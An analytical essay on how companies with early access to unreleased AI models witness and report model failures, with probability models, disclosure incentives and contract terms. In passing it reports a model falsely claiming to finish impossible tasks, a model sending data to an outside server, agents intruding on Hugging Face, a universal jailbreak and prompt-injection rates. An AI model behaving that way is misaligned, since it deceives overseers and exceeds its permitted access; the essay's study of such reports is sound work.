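# Commercial early-access partners as witnesses to AI model failures

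## Who gets a model before release, and what they can see

In the summer of 2022, according to Microsoft's *Building the New Bing*, OpenAI gave Microsoft the language model that became GPT-4. OpenAI released GPT-4 to the public in March 2023. Which of the model's failures could Microsoft see in those months, and how would outsiders have heard of them?

Microsoft was an early-access partner, meaning a company that uses a model before general release and has a commercial interest in it. AI developers share unreleased models with outside companies because those companies try the model on work that a laboratory's own staff would not think of, and because they can then have products ready on release day. These companies are therefore among the first outsiders who can see the model fail. A failure is behaviour by a model, or by a product built on it, that is false, harmful, insecure or outside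 what it had authority to do. But the companies were not hired as witnesses, and many of them earn money from a smooth launch.

### Five kinds of early user

A cloud partner hosts a developer's model and sells access to it, and sometimes owns part of the developer. An integrator builds its own product on another company's model. A launch customer is a business that gets the model early and often lets the developer use its name or a quotation in the release announcement. Other outsiders test the model rather than use it. A paid evaluator is a firm that tests models for clients, including the developers of those models. An independent tester neither sells the model nor depends on the developer for income.

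| Early user | Money | When it gets the model | What it wants from the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud partner | Pays for data centres, sometimes invests in the developer; earns from selling access | Up to months ahead | Demand for the model, and a higher value for any stake it owns |
| Integrator | Pays the developer for use; earns from its own product | Days ahead, sometimes weeks | A better product, ready on the day |
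| Launch customer | Pays the developer for use | Days ahead, sometimes weeks | A head start, some publicity, a say in the final version |
| Paid evaluator | Takes fees from developers | Days to weeks ahead | More testing work |
| Independent tester | Lives on public money, grants or a salary from elsewhere | Days to weeks ahead, sometimes longer | Nothing commercial, though it may want access to the next model |

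These kinds of partner overlap. Microsoft was a cloud partner, an investor and, through its search engine Bing, an integrator. Anthropic's *Behind the model launch* (2026), an article about early users of the model Claude Opus 4.6, features Harvey (AI software for lawyers), bolt.new and Lovable (tools that build apps from written requests) and the e-commerce company Shopify. Harvey, bolt.new and Lovable sell products that run on Claude, so they are integrators, and by giving Anthropic quotations for the article they also act as launch customers. Launch customers' quotations are meant to endorse the model, which separates them from red-teamers, who deliberately try to make a model fail in order to find its faults. In its acknowledgements for an earlier model, OpenAI wrote that taking part in red-teaming "is not an endorsement" of its deployment plans.

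Anthropic gives its early customers a model only days before everyone else. OpenAI has given some of its early customers longer. In June 2026, at the request of the US government, it offered GPT-5.6 first to a small group of trusted partners and planned a general release in the following weeks, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). (A system card reports a developer's tests of a model at release.) GPT-6 Astra went first to customers in an OpenAI programme named Daybreak and was to become available later on AWS, Amazon's cloud, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* describes a model for finding and exploiting security flaws that OpenAI released to a small group of vetted customers, with other approved customers to follow over some weeks.

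Testers work in similarly short windows. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, had access to GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, and the model came out on 23 April. Individual experts may spend less time. Lauren Kahn, a research fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, told Gaulkin (2023), in *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things*, that she spent about ten hours on GPT-4 before its release. OpenAI has since promised to let outside groups assess models during training, but Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* that the company named no partner and set no terms of access.

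### Four steps, and the Be My Eyes pilot

The public learns of a model failure only if the failure occurs, someone notices it, someone attributes it to the model, and someone tells others. All four happened in an early pilot of GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images.

Be My Eyes makes tools for people who are blind or have low vision, and can connect them with sighted volunteers. From March 2023 it worked with OpenAI on Be My AI, which describes photographs that users take with their phones. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) reports that nearly 200 blind and low-vision people tested it from March to early August, and that by September it had 16,000 users, who requested an average of 25,000 descriptions a day.

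One of the testers reported that Be My AI had "very confidently" told them about a menu item that was not there. A blind diner cannot check the menu by looking, so they may need a waiter or companion to notice the error. Even then, the cause may be unclear, since the photograph might be blurred, Be My Eyes might have set the tool up badly, or the model might have made the dish up. If the tester complains to Be My Eyes and Be My Eyes passes the complaint to OpenAI, the report is still private, and other users won't learn of it unless somebody decides to make it public.

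In this case OpenAI disclosed the failures, including the invented menu item, in the card it published on 25 September 2023. The card listed hallucinations (invented content), basic errors stated in a matter-of-fact tone, and limitations that came from "product design, policy, and the model". It said the errors had become rarer and milder over the test but gave no rates. Be My Eyes did warn its testers and users against relying on the tool to read prescriptions, check ingredients for allergens or cross the street. But its part in the customer story that OpenAI published earlier that year was praise. Be My Eyes called one use of the tool "game changing", and tests with its own employees, begun in early February, had gone so well that it expected to give users the feature within weeks.

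### What partners see that testers miss

Volume is the partners' plainest advantage, and a short formula shows how much it is worth. Suppose a fault turns up in a share p of conversations, and that one conversation has no influence on the next. A single conversation passes without the fault with probability 1 − p, and n conversations in a row do so with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one occurrence is therefore

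1 − (1 − p)^n

A fault that occurs once in 10,000 conversations has about a 3% chance of appearing in 300 test conversations and about a 99% chance of appearing in 50,000 user conversations. Ten hours of testing, at two minutes per conversation, produces 300 conversations, and Be My AI handled 50,000 requests in two days.

| How often the fault occurs | 300 conversations | 25,000 (one day of Be My AI) | 50,000 |
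|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | 92% | 99% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.3% | 22% | 39% |

Rates of this order occur in practice. When OpenAI replayed its own staff's coding sessions with GPT-5.5, an automated monitor rated 1 in 10,000 results at severity 3 on a misbehaviour scale from 0 to 4. OpenAI forecast that about 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns with GPT-5.6 Sol would break its harassment policy.

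For a 95% chance of seeing a fault at least once, a tester needs about 3/p conversations, where p is the chance that the fault appears in any one conversation. A 1-in-10,000 fault therefore takes about 30,000 conversations. A tester who sees no faults in 300 conversations can rule out, with 95% confidence, only faults more common than about 1 in 100.

The formula assumes that a fault is equally likely in every conversation, but some faults are concentrated in one kind of work. For example, a fault might affect 1 in 100 requests in a narrow kind of legal work that makes up 1% of all use, so its overall rate is again 1 in 10,000. A tester whose 300 conversations include none of this work will miss it, while a law firm that does nothing else has a 95% chance of meeting it in its first 300. This seems to me a better argument for partners as witnesses than volume. A few days of early access may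 not bring much volume, but it does let partners try the model on their own hard cases. Anthropic says that Harvey had experienced lawyers try Opus 4.6 and also ran it on BigLaw Bench, Harvey's own set of legal tasks, and that staff at bolt.new avoided sharing first impressions so as not to bias each other.

One limit on a partner's advantage in volume is that its users are less likely to notice faults. A tester reads the transcripts, whereas a partner's users mostly want to get on with their work. If users recognise only one occurrence in a hundred, the chance that anyone catches a 1-in-10,000 fault in 50,000 conversations drops from 99% to about 5%. That is only slightly better than the roughly 3% chance for a tester who reads 300 transcripts closely.

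Good testers look for failures instead of sampling at random, so each attempt is more likely to find one. Experts at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. This single method got round the model's safeguards on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. Gray Swan, a company that builds tools for attacking AI systems, tried to plant hostile instructions in material that GPT-6 Astra would read during a task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) estimates the chance of at least one success within 15 attempts at 8.5%, against 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At rates like these, testers don't need 50,000 conversations to find a failure. Partners are better placed to find faults that nobody thought to look for.

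Developers have also begun to close the gap themselves. For the GPT-5.6 forecast, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations, had the new model write a different final reply, and labelled the results automatically. This approximates real use before any real user has the model. The forecast covered only text conversations in ChatGPT, from people who let OpenAI use their data, and replaced only the final turn. It did not cover the model's use in other products, such as a law firm's document system or a shop's ordering software.

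### What partners cannot see

A partner sees the model's inputs and outputs. It usually has no access to the weights (the numbers a model learns in training that determine its behaviour), and it does not know what was in the training data or what the developer rewarded. So it can report that the model invents menu items but can rarely explain why. Testers sometimes get more access than partners. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI switched off content filters for SecureBio and gave the UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an extra version of the model that refused fewer requests.

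Partners also do not see one another's results, which makes it hard for them to recognize a rare fault. OpenAI had nearly 200 early-access partners for GPT-5.5. Suppose that each held 300 conversations (an invented figure) and that the model had a fault that appeared in 1 in 10,000 conversations. The fault would turn up about six times in 60,000 conversations, so at least one partner would almost certainly see it. But the chance that even one partner would see it twice is under one in ten. About six companies would each have one odd transcript and could reasonably dismiss it as a fluke. Only the developer could see a pattern, if all of them reported it.

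A model developer can also examine partners' traffic without waiting for their reports. During the 2023 tests of GPT-4V, more than a thousand outside developers had access for three months, and OpenAI analysed samples of their traffic to see how people used the model for medical advice or to identify people in photographs. In this arrangement, a partner sees less of the traffic but knows what its own users were trying to do, while the model developer knows whether the same thing happened elsewhere.

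### Is it the model or the product?

Many reports of failures probably stall because it is hard to identify the cause. In 2023, Bing combined an OpenAI model with Prometheus, which Microsoft described as its "proprietary way of working with the OpenAI model". A false answer from Bing could come from the model, Prometheus, or a web page that the system had retrieved. Users could not tell which, and even Microsoft would have had to investigate.

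The clean test of whether the model caused a fault is to replace the model, change nothing else and see whether the fault persists. Companies find this hard. Marshall (2026), in *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*, reported on a VentureBeat survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Of the respondents, 47% said their company had replaced the model in a working system within the past year while keeping the application around it. Of those, 70% said the swap took a few weeks or more of extra engineering, 36% said more than a month, and only 13% described it as close to a configuration change. Weeks of rework also change the application, so if the fault disappears, the integrator cannot be sure whether the new model or the rework removed it. An integrator with only days of early access doesn't have time for that work, but it can run the same task on the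 previous model as a rougher check.

Developers also misattribute failures, even with full access. GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 on a test of hateful content, worse than its predecessor's 0.943. OpenAI investigated and found that the lower score came from requests to translate such content, which its rules allow. In September 2026, OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's published scores on a health test because it had misconfigured the original run. An outsider who saw either model's original scores would have had good reason to blame the model.

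An unreleased model also changes while partners are testing it. SecureBio tested two versions of GPT-5.5 that differed slightly from the one OpenAI released, and planned to repeat its tests on the final version. Early users influence the released version, which is partly why they get access, so a fault that a partner sees may be gone by launch. If the partner described the fault afterwards, its account could be accurate but no longer apply to the released model.

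Rare faults are even harder to confirm. In October 2026 Cohere, a Canadian AI company, announced that in a security test a model from Alibaba had tried to send a test payload to an Alibaba server in Beijing. Franzen (2026) reported in *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'* that Cohere saw this less than once per 100,000 evaluation calls, and that when its researchers repeated the prompt, the model did as they had asked. This proves little, since a fault this rare could easily fail to appear on the next attempt. Critics attacked the design of the test and pointed out that Cohere sells competing models. Cohere was not an early-access partner, and Alibaba had already published the model, so the critics could download it and test it themselves. Nobody outside the early-access group can do that with an unreleased model.

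### Partners' findings in system cards

In 2023, OpenAI included a section on its early users in the GPT-4V system card, titled "Learnings from early access". The GPT-5.5 system card of April 2026 has no such section. OpenAI mentions the nearly 200 early-access partners once, in the introduction, as a source of feedback on real use cases, but does not report what they found.

The card contains a fair amount of bad news, so it does not follow that OpenAI was hiding it. OpenAI reports the UK institute's jailbreak and admits that a configuration problem kept the institute from checking whether the final safeguards worked. It also includes a result from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception: GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, against 7% for GPT-5.4. SecureBio, the American centre and the security company Irregular each have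 a section with results as well. Unlike these outside testers, commercial partners have no regular place in the document. Perhaps most of their feedback concerned speed, price or style, which would not belong in a safety document, but a reader cannot tell from the card.

Anthropic's article on Opus 4.6, a piece of marketing, leaves a similar gap. Anthropic writes that "not all of the feedback was glowing" and that candour about faults is the point, but names no fault in the new model. The failures it does describe are those of earlier Claude models, one of which had failed more than five times on a software bug that Opus 4.6 diagnosed at the first attempt. Ben Lafferty, an engineer at Shopify, said that this was one of the first early-access periods in which he had no substantial feedback to give. This suggests that he did have such feedback in most earlier periods, and it presumably went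 to Anthropic.

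## What a partner gains and loses by reporting a failure

Anthropic's article does not describe any faults Shopify may have found in earlier Claude models. Most companies in Shopify's place would probably also tell only the developer, and the seriousness of the fault is only part of the reason. In a hypothetical case, a company that sells contract-review software to law firms gets an unreleased model ten days early and plans to ship a product on release day. It then finds that the model sometimes inserts a clause that is not in the contract.

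### Silence, complaint and departure

The company has four options. It can keep quiet and launch, report the fault only to the developer, disclose it publicly to its customers or the press, or move its product to another developer's model without giving a reason.

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of such choices in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When a firm's product gets worse, he argued, customers can leave ("exit") or complain ("voice"). If they leave, the firm loses money and its managers have to guess why. Managers can learn what went wrong from complaints. Hirschman also observed that the customers who care most about quality are often the first to leave, so a firm can lose the people whose complaints would have been most useful.

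Moving to another model is exit, and the VentureBeat survey suggests that it is common. But companies also change models over price and speed, so an outsider who notices a switch learns almost nothing about the model's faults. The developer may see only that the customer's bill has shrunk. Exit also tends to take weeks, which is too long for the contract-review company, which has ten days.

A private report and a public disclosure are both voice in Hirschman's sense, but the public hears only the disclosure.

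### When a public warning pays

A simple rule helps to separate the company's reasons. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and it compares public disclosure with silence. The company gains by disclosing if

R + pH > D + A + K

where

- R is the credit it earns for the warning, for instance a name for honesty among its customers;
- p is the chance that the fault comes to light anyway;
- H is the damage it avoids, if the fault does come to light, by having warned first;
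- D is the sales it loses because the warning puts buyers off its own product;
- A is the expected cost of losing access to the developer's models;
- K is the legal cost, including any claim under the confidentiality terms it signed.

Let R = 1, H = 20, D = 6, A = 3 and K = 1, in any unit of money. Disclosure then costs 6 + 3 + 1 = 10. If the probability p that the fault comes out anyway is 20%, disclosure is worth 1 + 0.2 × 20 = 5, so the company keeps quiet. At 50%, it is worth 1 + 0.5 × 20 = 11, so the company discloses the fault. The cost and benefit are equal at p = (10 − 1) / 20 = 0.45.

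Most of the gain in this example comes from H, which counts only if the fault becomes public. A chatbot that insults one user in fifty will be in the news within hours, but a clause invented in one contract in ten thousand may never be reported. Partners are best placed to find these rare and specialised faults, so the rule predicts that they will stay silent when their evidence would be most useful to everyone else.

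### Why most complaints stay private

Public disclosure looks even worse for a partner when compared with a private report to the developer. Reporting privately takes some staff time but doesn't reduce sales. It creates little legal risk, because the developer already knows its own model's secrets. It may even improve the partner's standing, since developers give early access partly to get such reports. The developer can also fix the fault before any customer encounters it.

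Suppose that the report costs half a unit and has a 50% chance of getting the fault fixed in time. Suppose too that a fix saves the company the same damage H that an early warning would have saved. The private report is then worth 0.5 × 20p − 0.5. With the other numbers as before, the net gains over silence are:

| Chance that the fault surfaces anyway | Private report | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|
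| 20% | 1.5 | −5 |
| 50% | 4.5 | 1 |
| 90% | 8.5 | 9 |

At 50%, disclosure beats silence but the private report beats both. Disclosure becomes the best option only when p is above 85%.

That threshold depends heavily on whether the developer acts on private reports. If a private report has only a 10% chance of getting the fault fixed, going public becomes the best option at about 47%. A developer that fixes what partners report therefore gives them less reason to go public. Its users benefit from the fixes, but the public record understates how many faults partners found. Partners have more reason to go public when a developer ignores reports, although those that expect to be ignored may not report at all.

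The company can also report privately first and go public later if nothing changes. The threat of going public weakens with time, though, because by release day the company may have shipped its product and let the developer quote it. Customers who then hear a warning will ask how long the company had known.

### Who has more reason to speak

Other witnesses gain and lose different amounts by reporting a failure. The table below repeats the values from the contract-review company example and adds more invented values for other witnesses, chosen to show which term most affects the result.

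| Witness | What changes | Disclosure beats silence when |
|---|---|---|
| Contract-review company | Nothing | p is above 45% |
| Integrator with several suppliers | D falls to 2, A to 0.5 | p is above 12.5% |
| Company that the model has harmed | p is already about 90% | It already does |
| Seller of evaluations | R rises to 6, D falls to 0, A rises to 6 | p is above 5% |
| Rival developer | H and A fall to 0, D becomes −4 | Always |

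An integrator that offers models from several developers can steer customers to another model, so it loses fewer sales if it warns them about one, and losing access to that model does it less harm. Integrators that rely on one developer have the most to lose from reporting a failure.

Victims are in a different position from partners because their own customers and staff can often see the harm and will talk about it. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had no launch to protect when, in July 2026, it disclosed an intrusion that turned out to be the work of OpenAI's agents during a test.

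A company that sells evaluations also advertises its work when it publishes a fault. But the developers it tests may be its clients, so the table doubles A from 6 to 12, which raises the threshold from 5% to 35%. An evaluator with one dominant client can therefore be almost as reluctant to report a fault as an integrator.

A rival gains sales when a competitor's model looks bad, so D becomes negative and the rival benefits from disclosure at any value of p. But it would also benefit from disclosing a trivial fault, a point critics made when Cohere reported on Alibaba's model.

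### Windsurf and Cursor lose a supplier

Recent events give some evidence about only one term in the rule, A. A is the chance of losing access multiplied by the value of that access, so a 10% chance of losing access worth 30 gives the 3 in the example. Both factors became visible when two developers withdrew, or said they would withdraw, models from makers of coding tools.

Windsurf let programmers choose among models from several developers. In June 2025, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to its Claude models with less than a week's notice, days after Bloomberg reported that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf for $3 billion, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). Windsurf found some capacity at other providers, stopped offering the affected models directly to free and trial users, and cut the price of Google's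 Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter.

Anthropic first explained that it was "prioritizing capacity for sustainable partnerships", as quoted in the news digest *Gemini 2.5 Pro June update now available in preview*. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, then gave the main reason: "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI." He added that Anthropic was short of computing power. The company Cognition, rather than OpenAI, became Windsurf's new owner, and on 16 July Windsurf's paying users got direct access to Claude Sonnet 4.

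OpenAI's dispute with Cursor, another coding tool, also began with a purchase. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, completed its $60 billion takeover of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later OpenAI gave notice that it would end Cursor's contract on 12 November. OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms, because Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought it, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. xAI had done so by using the output of OpenAI's models to train its own, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026). OpenAI's agreement with Cursor allowed it to cancel only within a limited time after a change of owner.

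The cut-off never happened. OpenAI extended the deadline when it arrived, and on 2 December the two companies announced a new agreement (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build*). Cursor, by then renamed Grok Build, would offer OpenAI's whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. OpenAI said the deal strengthened protections around the use of its models and their outputs. Neither company disclosed the financial terms, according to *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (The Standard, 2026).

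Anthropic and OpenAI both cited who owned, or was about to own, the customer, and neither gave criticism of its models as a reason. A third case fits the same pattern. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, Anthropic barred xAI's developers from Claude in January 2026. These episodes are evidence that integrators depend on developers, but not that developers punish partners who criticise them.

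They don't rule it out either. A developer that wanted to punish a critic would be unlikely to announce it, and Anthropic's first explanation left out the reason Kaplan gave later. The developer also wouldn't need to cancel a contract. It could leave the company off the early-access list for the next model, and nobody outside would notice. A partner deciding whether to speak has to guess at that risk, and it knows from Windsurf's experience that access can be cut with little notice.

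The size of the loss varies widely. Windsurf was recommending Claude models to its users at the time and could not find enough capacity elsewhere to meet demand. Cursor was much less exposed. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, said OpenAI's models served about 5% of its user traffic, and Anthropic promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor. Cursor also had eleven weeks' notice. Its users could have kept using OpenAI's models through their own accounts or through cloud services such as Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*.

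Such detours work for released models, but not for a model that only the developer can supply. OpenAI was stricter about future models: Cursor could keep the existing ones until November but would get no new ones. For an early-access partner, this is probably the larger part of A. A partner that loses its head start on the next model may lose customers, even if it can buy the same model on release day like everyone else.

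Developers depend on partners too. OpenAI did not explain its change of mind about Cursor. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports TechCrunch's speculation that OpenAI wanted revenue from a popular tool before going public, and that SpaceX wanted to keep OpenAI's models in a product it had just paid $60 billion for. If that is right, a partner with enough users can complain at less risk than a small one.

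The two companies also differed in how they complained. Windsurf protested publicly after Anthropic had made its decision, when it had already lost most of what a protest could put at risk. In what now appears as Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), it wrote that it had been willing to pay for the capacity and that Anthropic's conduct would "harm many in the industry". Truell, who still hoped to keep OpenAI's models, was milder. He wrote that Cursor had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure" and that the two teams were talking. Both complaints were about access and gave users no information about how the models fail.

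### Why silence does not give bad news away

A well-known economic argument holds that none of this should matter much. Sanford Grossman and, independently, Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News* (1981) showed that under certain conditions sellers cannot hide bad news, because buyers will assume the worst of anyone who keeps quiet. Economists call this unravelling.

If five sellers have goods worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and buyers cannot tell the goods apart, buyers offer the average, 3. The seller of the best good proves its value and gets 5. Buyers now know that a silent seller's good is worth at most 4, so they lower their offer to the average of the rest, 2.5. The sellers of the goods worth 3 and 4 then do better by proving their value, and the offer falls to 1.5. The seller of the good worth 2 does the same, and buyers can infer that the one seller still silent has the good worth 1.

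A partner's silence doesn't show that it found something wrong with a model. Readers could conclude that only if every partner that found the model sound came forward. Nearly 200 partners had early access to GPT-5.5, and it would be absurd to infer that each one missing from the launch publicity had discovered a serious fault.

Economists have long known that unravelling often fails. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) treats why sellers don't disclose voluntarily as one of the main theoretical problems in the field. According to Hotz and Xiao, unravelling requires that sellers can disclose in a way that others can verify and that costs next to nothing. Early access meets neither condition. A partner that speaks publicly can lose sales and access and face legal fees. It also cannot prove that a model is sound, since a clean run of tests does not rule out rare faults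 and outsiders cannot repeat the tests before release.

Buyers must also know that the seller is informed. The economist Ronald Dye showed in 1985 what happens when some sellers are not: those with bad news keep quiet and pass for sellers who know nothing, a result that *Certification Design with Common Values* sets against the original argument. For AI models the effect could be large. Suppose that 30% of models have a serious fault, that every partner which has examined a sound model can prove it and does, and that all others stay silent. The chance that a silent partner's model is faulty then depends on how many partners examined it closely enough to know:

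| Share of partners that know | Chance of a serious fault, given silence |
|---|---|
| 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 46% |
| 20% | 35% |
| 0% | 30% |

If one partner in five knows, silence raises a reader's estimate only from 30% to 35%. The public usually doesn't know this share, because developers rarely publish a full list of early users or describe what each one tried.

Another difficulty is that the theory is about sellers describing their own goods, whereas a partner is describing another company's model, and the developer decides whom to quote in the announcement. A partner with good news may go unquoted because no one asked it, or because it doesn't want competitors to learn how useful the model is. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) describes a furnace salesman who shows a customer a chart of one furnace model's low lifetime cost. A sensible customer wonders what the other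 charts looked like. Readers of a launch article can likewise wonder what the unquoted partners would have said, but they may not know how many there were.

A partner's silence can be more informative in special cases. If a company is known to have had early access to the model, and praised each of the developer's previous releases but not this one, a reader has some reason to wonder whether it found a problem. Even then, the company might have just missed a deadline or changed press officers.

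### How far to believe each witness

The same reasoning gives a rough guide to how much a reader should change their mind when a witness speaks or stays silent. It uses Bayes' rule, which starts from a prior (the estimate before any evidence) and adjusts it by how often each kind of model would produce that evidence. The inputs here are assumed rather than measured.

If 300 of 1,000 new models have a serious fault, and a commercial partner publicly criticises 20% of the faulty models and 1% of the sound ones, it will criticise 60 faulty models and 7 sound ones. A model it criticises therefore has about a 90% chance of having a serious fault, compared with 30% for all new models. Of the 933 models the partner says nothing about, 240, or about 26%, are faulty.

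An independent tester criticises 70% of the faulty models and 5% of the sound ones. That makes 210 correct criticisms and 35 mistaken ones.

| Witness | After criticism | After silence |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial partner | 90% | 26% |
| Independent tester | 86% | 12% |

The partner's criticism is slightly stronger evidence than the tester's, even though the partner misses or conceals four faults in five. Lawyers would recognise it as a statement against interest, which people tend to believe because it harms the interests of the person who makes it. A reader who hears nothing bad from the partner should be almost as worried as before, whereas silence from the tester cuts the estimated chance of a fault by more than half. The tester also criticises more models, about 245 against the partner's 67.

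The 90% estimate depends mostly on the assumption that partners seldom criticise a sound model. If they did so 3% of the time instead of 1%, the estimate would be 74%. A partner could easily criticise a sound model in good faith, for example by blaming it for a fault in the partner's own software. A rival might do so more often, because its conflict of interest gives it a reason to misreport what it saw. If a rival criticised 60% of faulty models and 30% of sound ones, its criticism would raise the estimate only to 46%, so being an outsider to the launch is not enough to make a witness reliable.

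If ten partners decided independently, each with the rates above, silence from all ten would lower the estimate from 30% to about 5%. But partners of one developer may share the same contract terms, release date and fear of losing access. In the extreme case, where they all speak or all keep quiet for the same reasons, ten silent partners provide no more evidence than one, and the estimate stays at 26%.

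Adding witnesses can even reduce what an audience learns. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, analysed witnesses who can prove what they know but lose something by revealing it. Under some conditions, the more one witness reveals, the less reason the others have to accept that loss. Among 200 partners, each may reasonably hope that someone else will complain. The result reverses when witnesses instead lose something by hiding information, and each witness's openness then encourages the others.

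### Partners who pay for a model's mistakes

This account of partners may be too gloomy, because they also have strong reasons to test a model hard on realistic work and to insist on repairs. A lawyer who relies on a clause the model invented will complain to the company that sold the software, not to the laboratory that trained the model. The company gives the refund, loses the client and perhaps faces a lawsuit. Unlike a tester, who can move on after writing a report, it also depends on the model every day.

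A partner also has reasons to be candid in public. Business customers pay integrators partly for judgement about which model to trust with which task, and a company that admits one model's faults may be more convincing when it recommends another. If a partner conceals a fault that later harms a customer, the concealment may do more damage than the fault. The example may therefore have set H much too low. If H is 60 instead of 20, disclosing is better than staying silent when p is above 15%.

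On this view, developers should welcome such partners. Early access is wasted on a company that reports only good news, and a developer that dropped its sharpest critics would learn of its model's faults from angry users after release. Large partners can also take their business elsewhere. Hirschman thought a believable threat to leave made complaints more effective, and an integrator that already offers several developers' models can make such a threat.

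Much of this is convincing about testing and private complaints, but it is weaker on public disclosure, because a partner can usually protect its own customers without telling other companies' customers. The contract-review company could check each clause against the original document, or send that task to a different model. After that, the fault can't do the company much harm. If H falls from 20 to 2, and the fault has a 50% chance of surfacing, the company gains only 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 by disclosing it and loses 10. The workaround may also be worth money as long as competitors don't know they need one.

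The partner's customers are safe at that point, but the fault can still harm people who use the same model through other products. The partner has even less reason to worry about a fault it happens to notice outside its own line of work. A legal-software company, for example, loses nothing if the model gives bad medical advice.

Windsurf's protest gives the more hopeful account a little support, because Windsurf spoke publicly when its users stood to lose service. But the protest was about supply, and it came after Anthropic had acted. If partners were as outspoken about faults, the Bayesian comparison's 20% chance that a partner criticizes a real fault would be too low. If that chance were 50%, with mistaken criticism still at 1%, a partner's criticism would raise a reader's estimate from 30% to 96%. Its silence would lower the estimate to 18%, which is closer to the independent tester's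 12% than to the original 30%.

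## What early-access contracts let partners say

The contract-review example used an invented figure for the legal cost of a public warning. A real company's cost depends on what it signed. It may have accepted the developer's standard terms, which are public, and also signed a separate early-access agreement, which outsiders can rarely see.

OpenAI's Services Agreement for business customers took effect on 31 May 2025, according to *New OpenAI Services Agreement*, a post on its developer forum. OpenAI replaced it on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which archives companies' terms. This section discusses the 2025 clauses, some of which OpenAI may have changed since. Anthropic's standard commercial terms date from 17 June 2025, and ConductAtlas found them still live on 21 October 2026. The clause letters below come from the version of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*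 for US government customers, which adapts some clauses to federal law.

| | OpenAI, Services Agreement, May 2025 | Anthropic, Commercial Terms, US government version |
|---|---|---|
| Is pre-release performance confidential? | Not named, but probably covered by the general definition (clauses 7 and 17) | Not named, but probably covered by the general definition (E.1) |
| May customers publish test results? | No specific ban; confidentiality still applies | No specific ban; confidentiality still applies |
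| Who approves publicity? | Each side needs the other's written permission every time (10) | Anthropic may name the customer, who can opt out (G) |
| Is there an exception for safety or security reports? | No, only for disclosure the law requires (7.3) | No, only for disclosure that a law or an order requires (E.3) |
| Does confidentiality outlast the contract? | Not in the list of clauses that survive (11.4) | Yes (I.4) |

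### The agreements nobody publishes

OpenAI and Anthropic can each add to these terms for a particular customer. In OpenAI's 2025 agreement, the order form, which records what a customer is buying, takes precedence if the documents conflict. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* allow it to present extra conditions that applicants must accept before joining programmes that give selected customers access to certain models or features.

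An early-access agreement could be stricter than the public terms, for instance by barring the partner from mentioning the model before a set date. It could also be looser. A large cloud partner might bargain for the right to warn its own customers, and testers such as METR negotiate separate terms for publishing their work. The public terms apply when nobody has negotiated anything else, which is probably the exception for a major unreleased model.

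Both developers publish terms for previews, but these deal mainly with liability. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, offer preview and early-access features "as-is", with no warranty that they will be free of errors or that OpenAI will ever release them. Neither OpenAI's preview section nor Anthropic's contains a rule on confidentiality or on publishing tests.

### Before launch, the partner owns the evidence but cannot explain it

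OpenAI and Anthropic both treat as confidential anything that one side marks as confidential or that the other side should reasonably understand to be confidential. An unannounced model's name, release date and abilities almost certainly qualify. An OpenAI customer may share such information only with affiliates (companies under the same ownership), employees, contractors and agents who need it and have promised to keep it secret. Anthropic's list of permitted recipients is similar.

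Both developers give the customer ownership of the model's answers, and Anthropic also treats the customer's inputs and outputs as the customer's confidential information. So if a model invents a clause in a contract, the company that ran the test owns the transcript. But the company can't tell outsiders that a particular developer's unreleased model wrote the clause, and without that fact the transcript is nearly useless as a warning.

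After launch the partner can say much more, since neither developer's confidentiality terms cover information that has become public through no fault of the customer. But releasing a model doesn't make public how an earlier version behaved, so a cautious partner would repeat its test on the released model and publish the new result. If the failure no longer appears, the partner can't safely report it, and the public may never learn that the developer had to fix it.

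Whether a partner can speak more freely after leaving depends on the contract. OpenAI's 2025 agreement lists the clauses that remain in force after the contract ends, and the confidentiality clause is not among them. On a plain reading, a former customer is freer to talk than a current one, so Hirschman's "exit" might lead to "voice", although trade-secret law would still protect some of what the customer learned. Anthropic's confidentiality clause remains in force after termination, so leaving would do little to free its former customers to talk.

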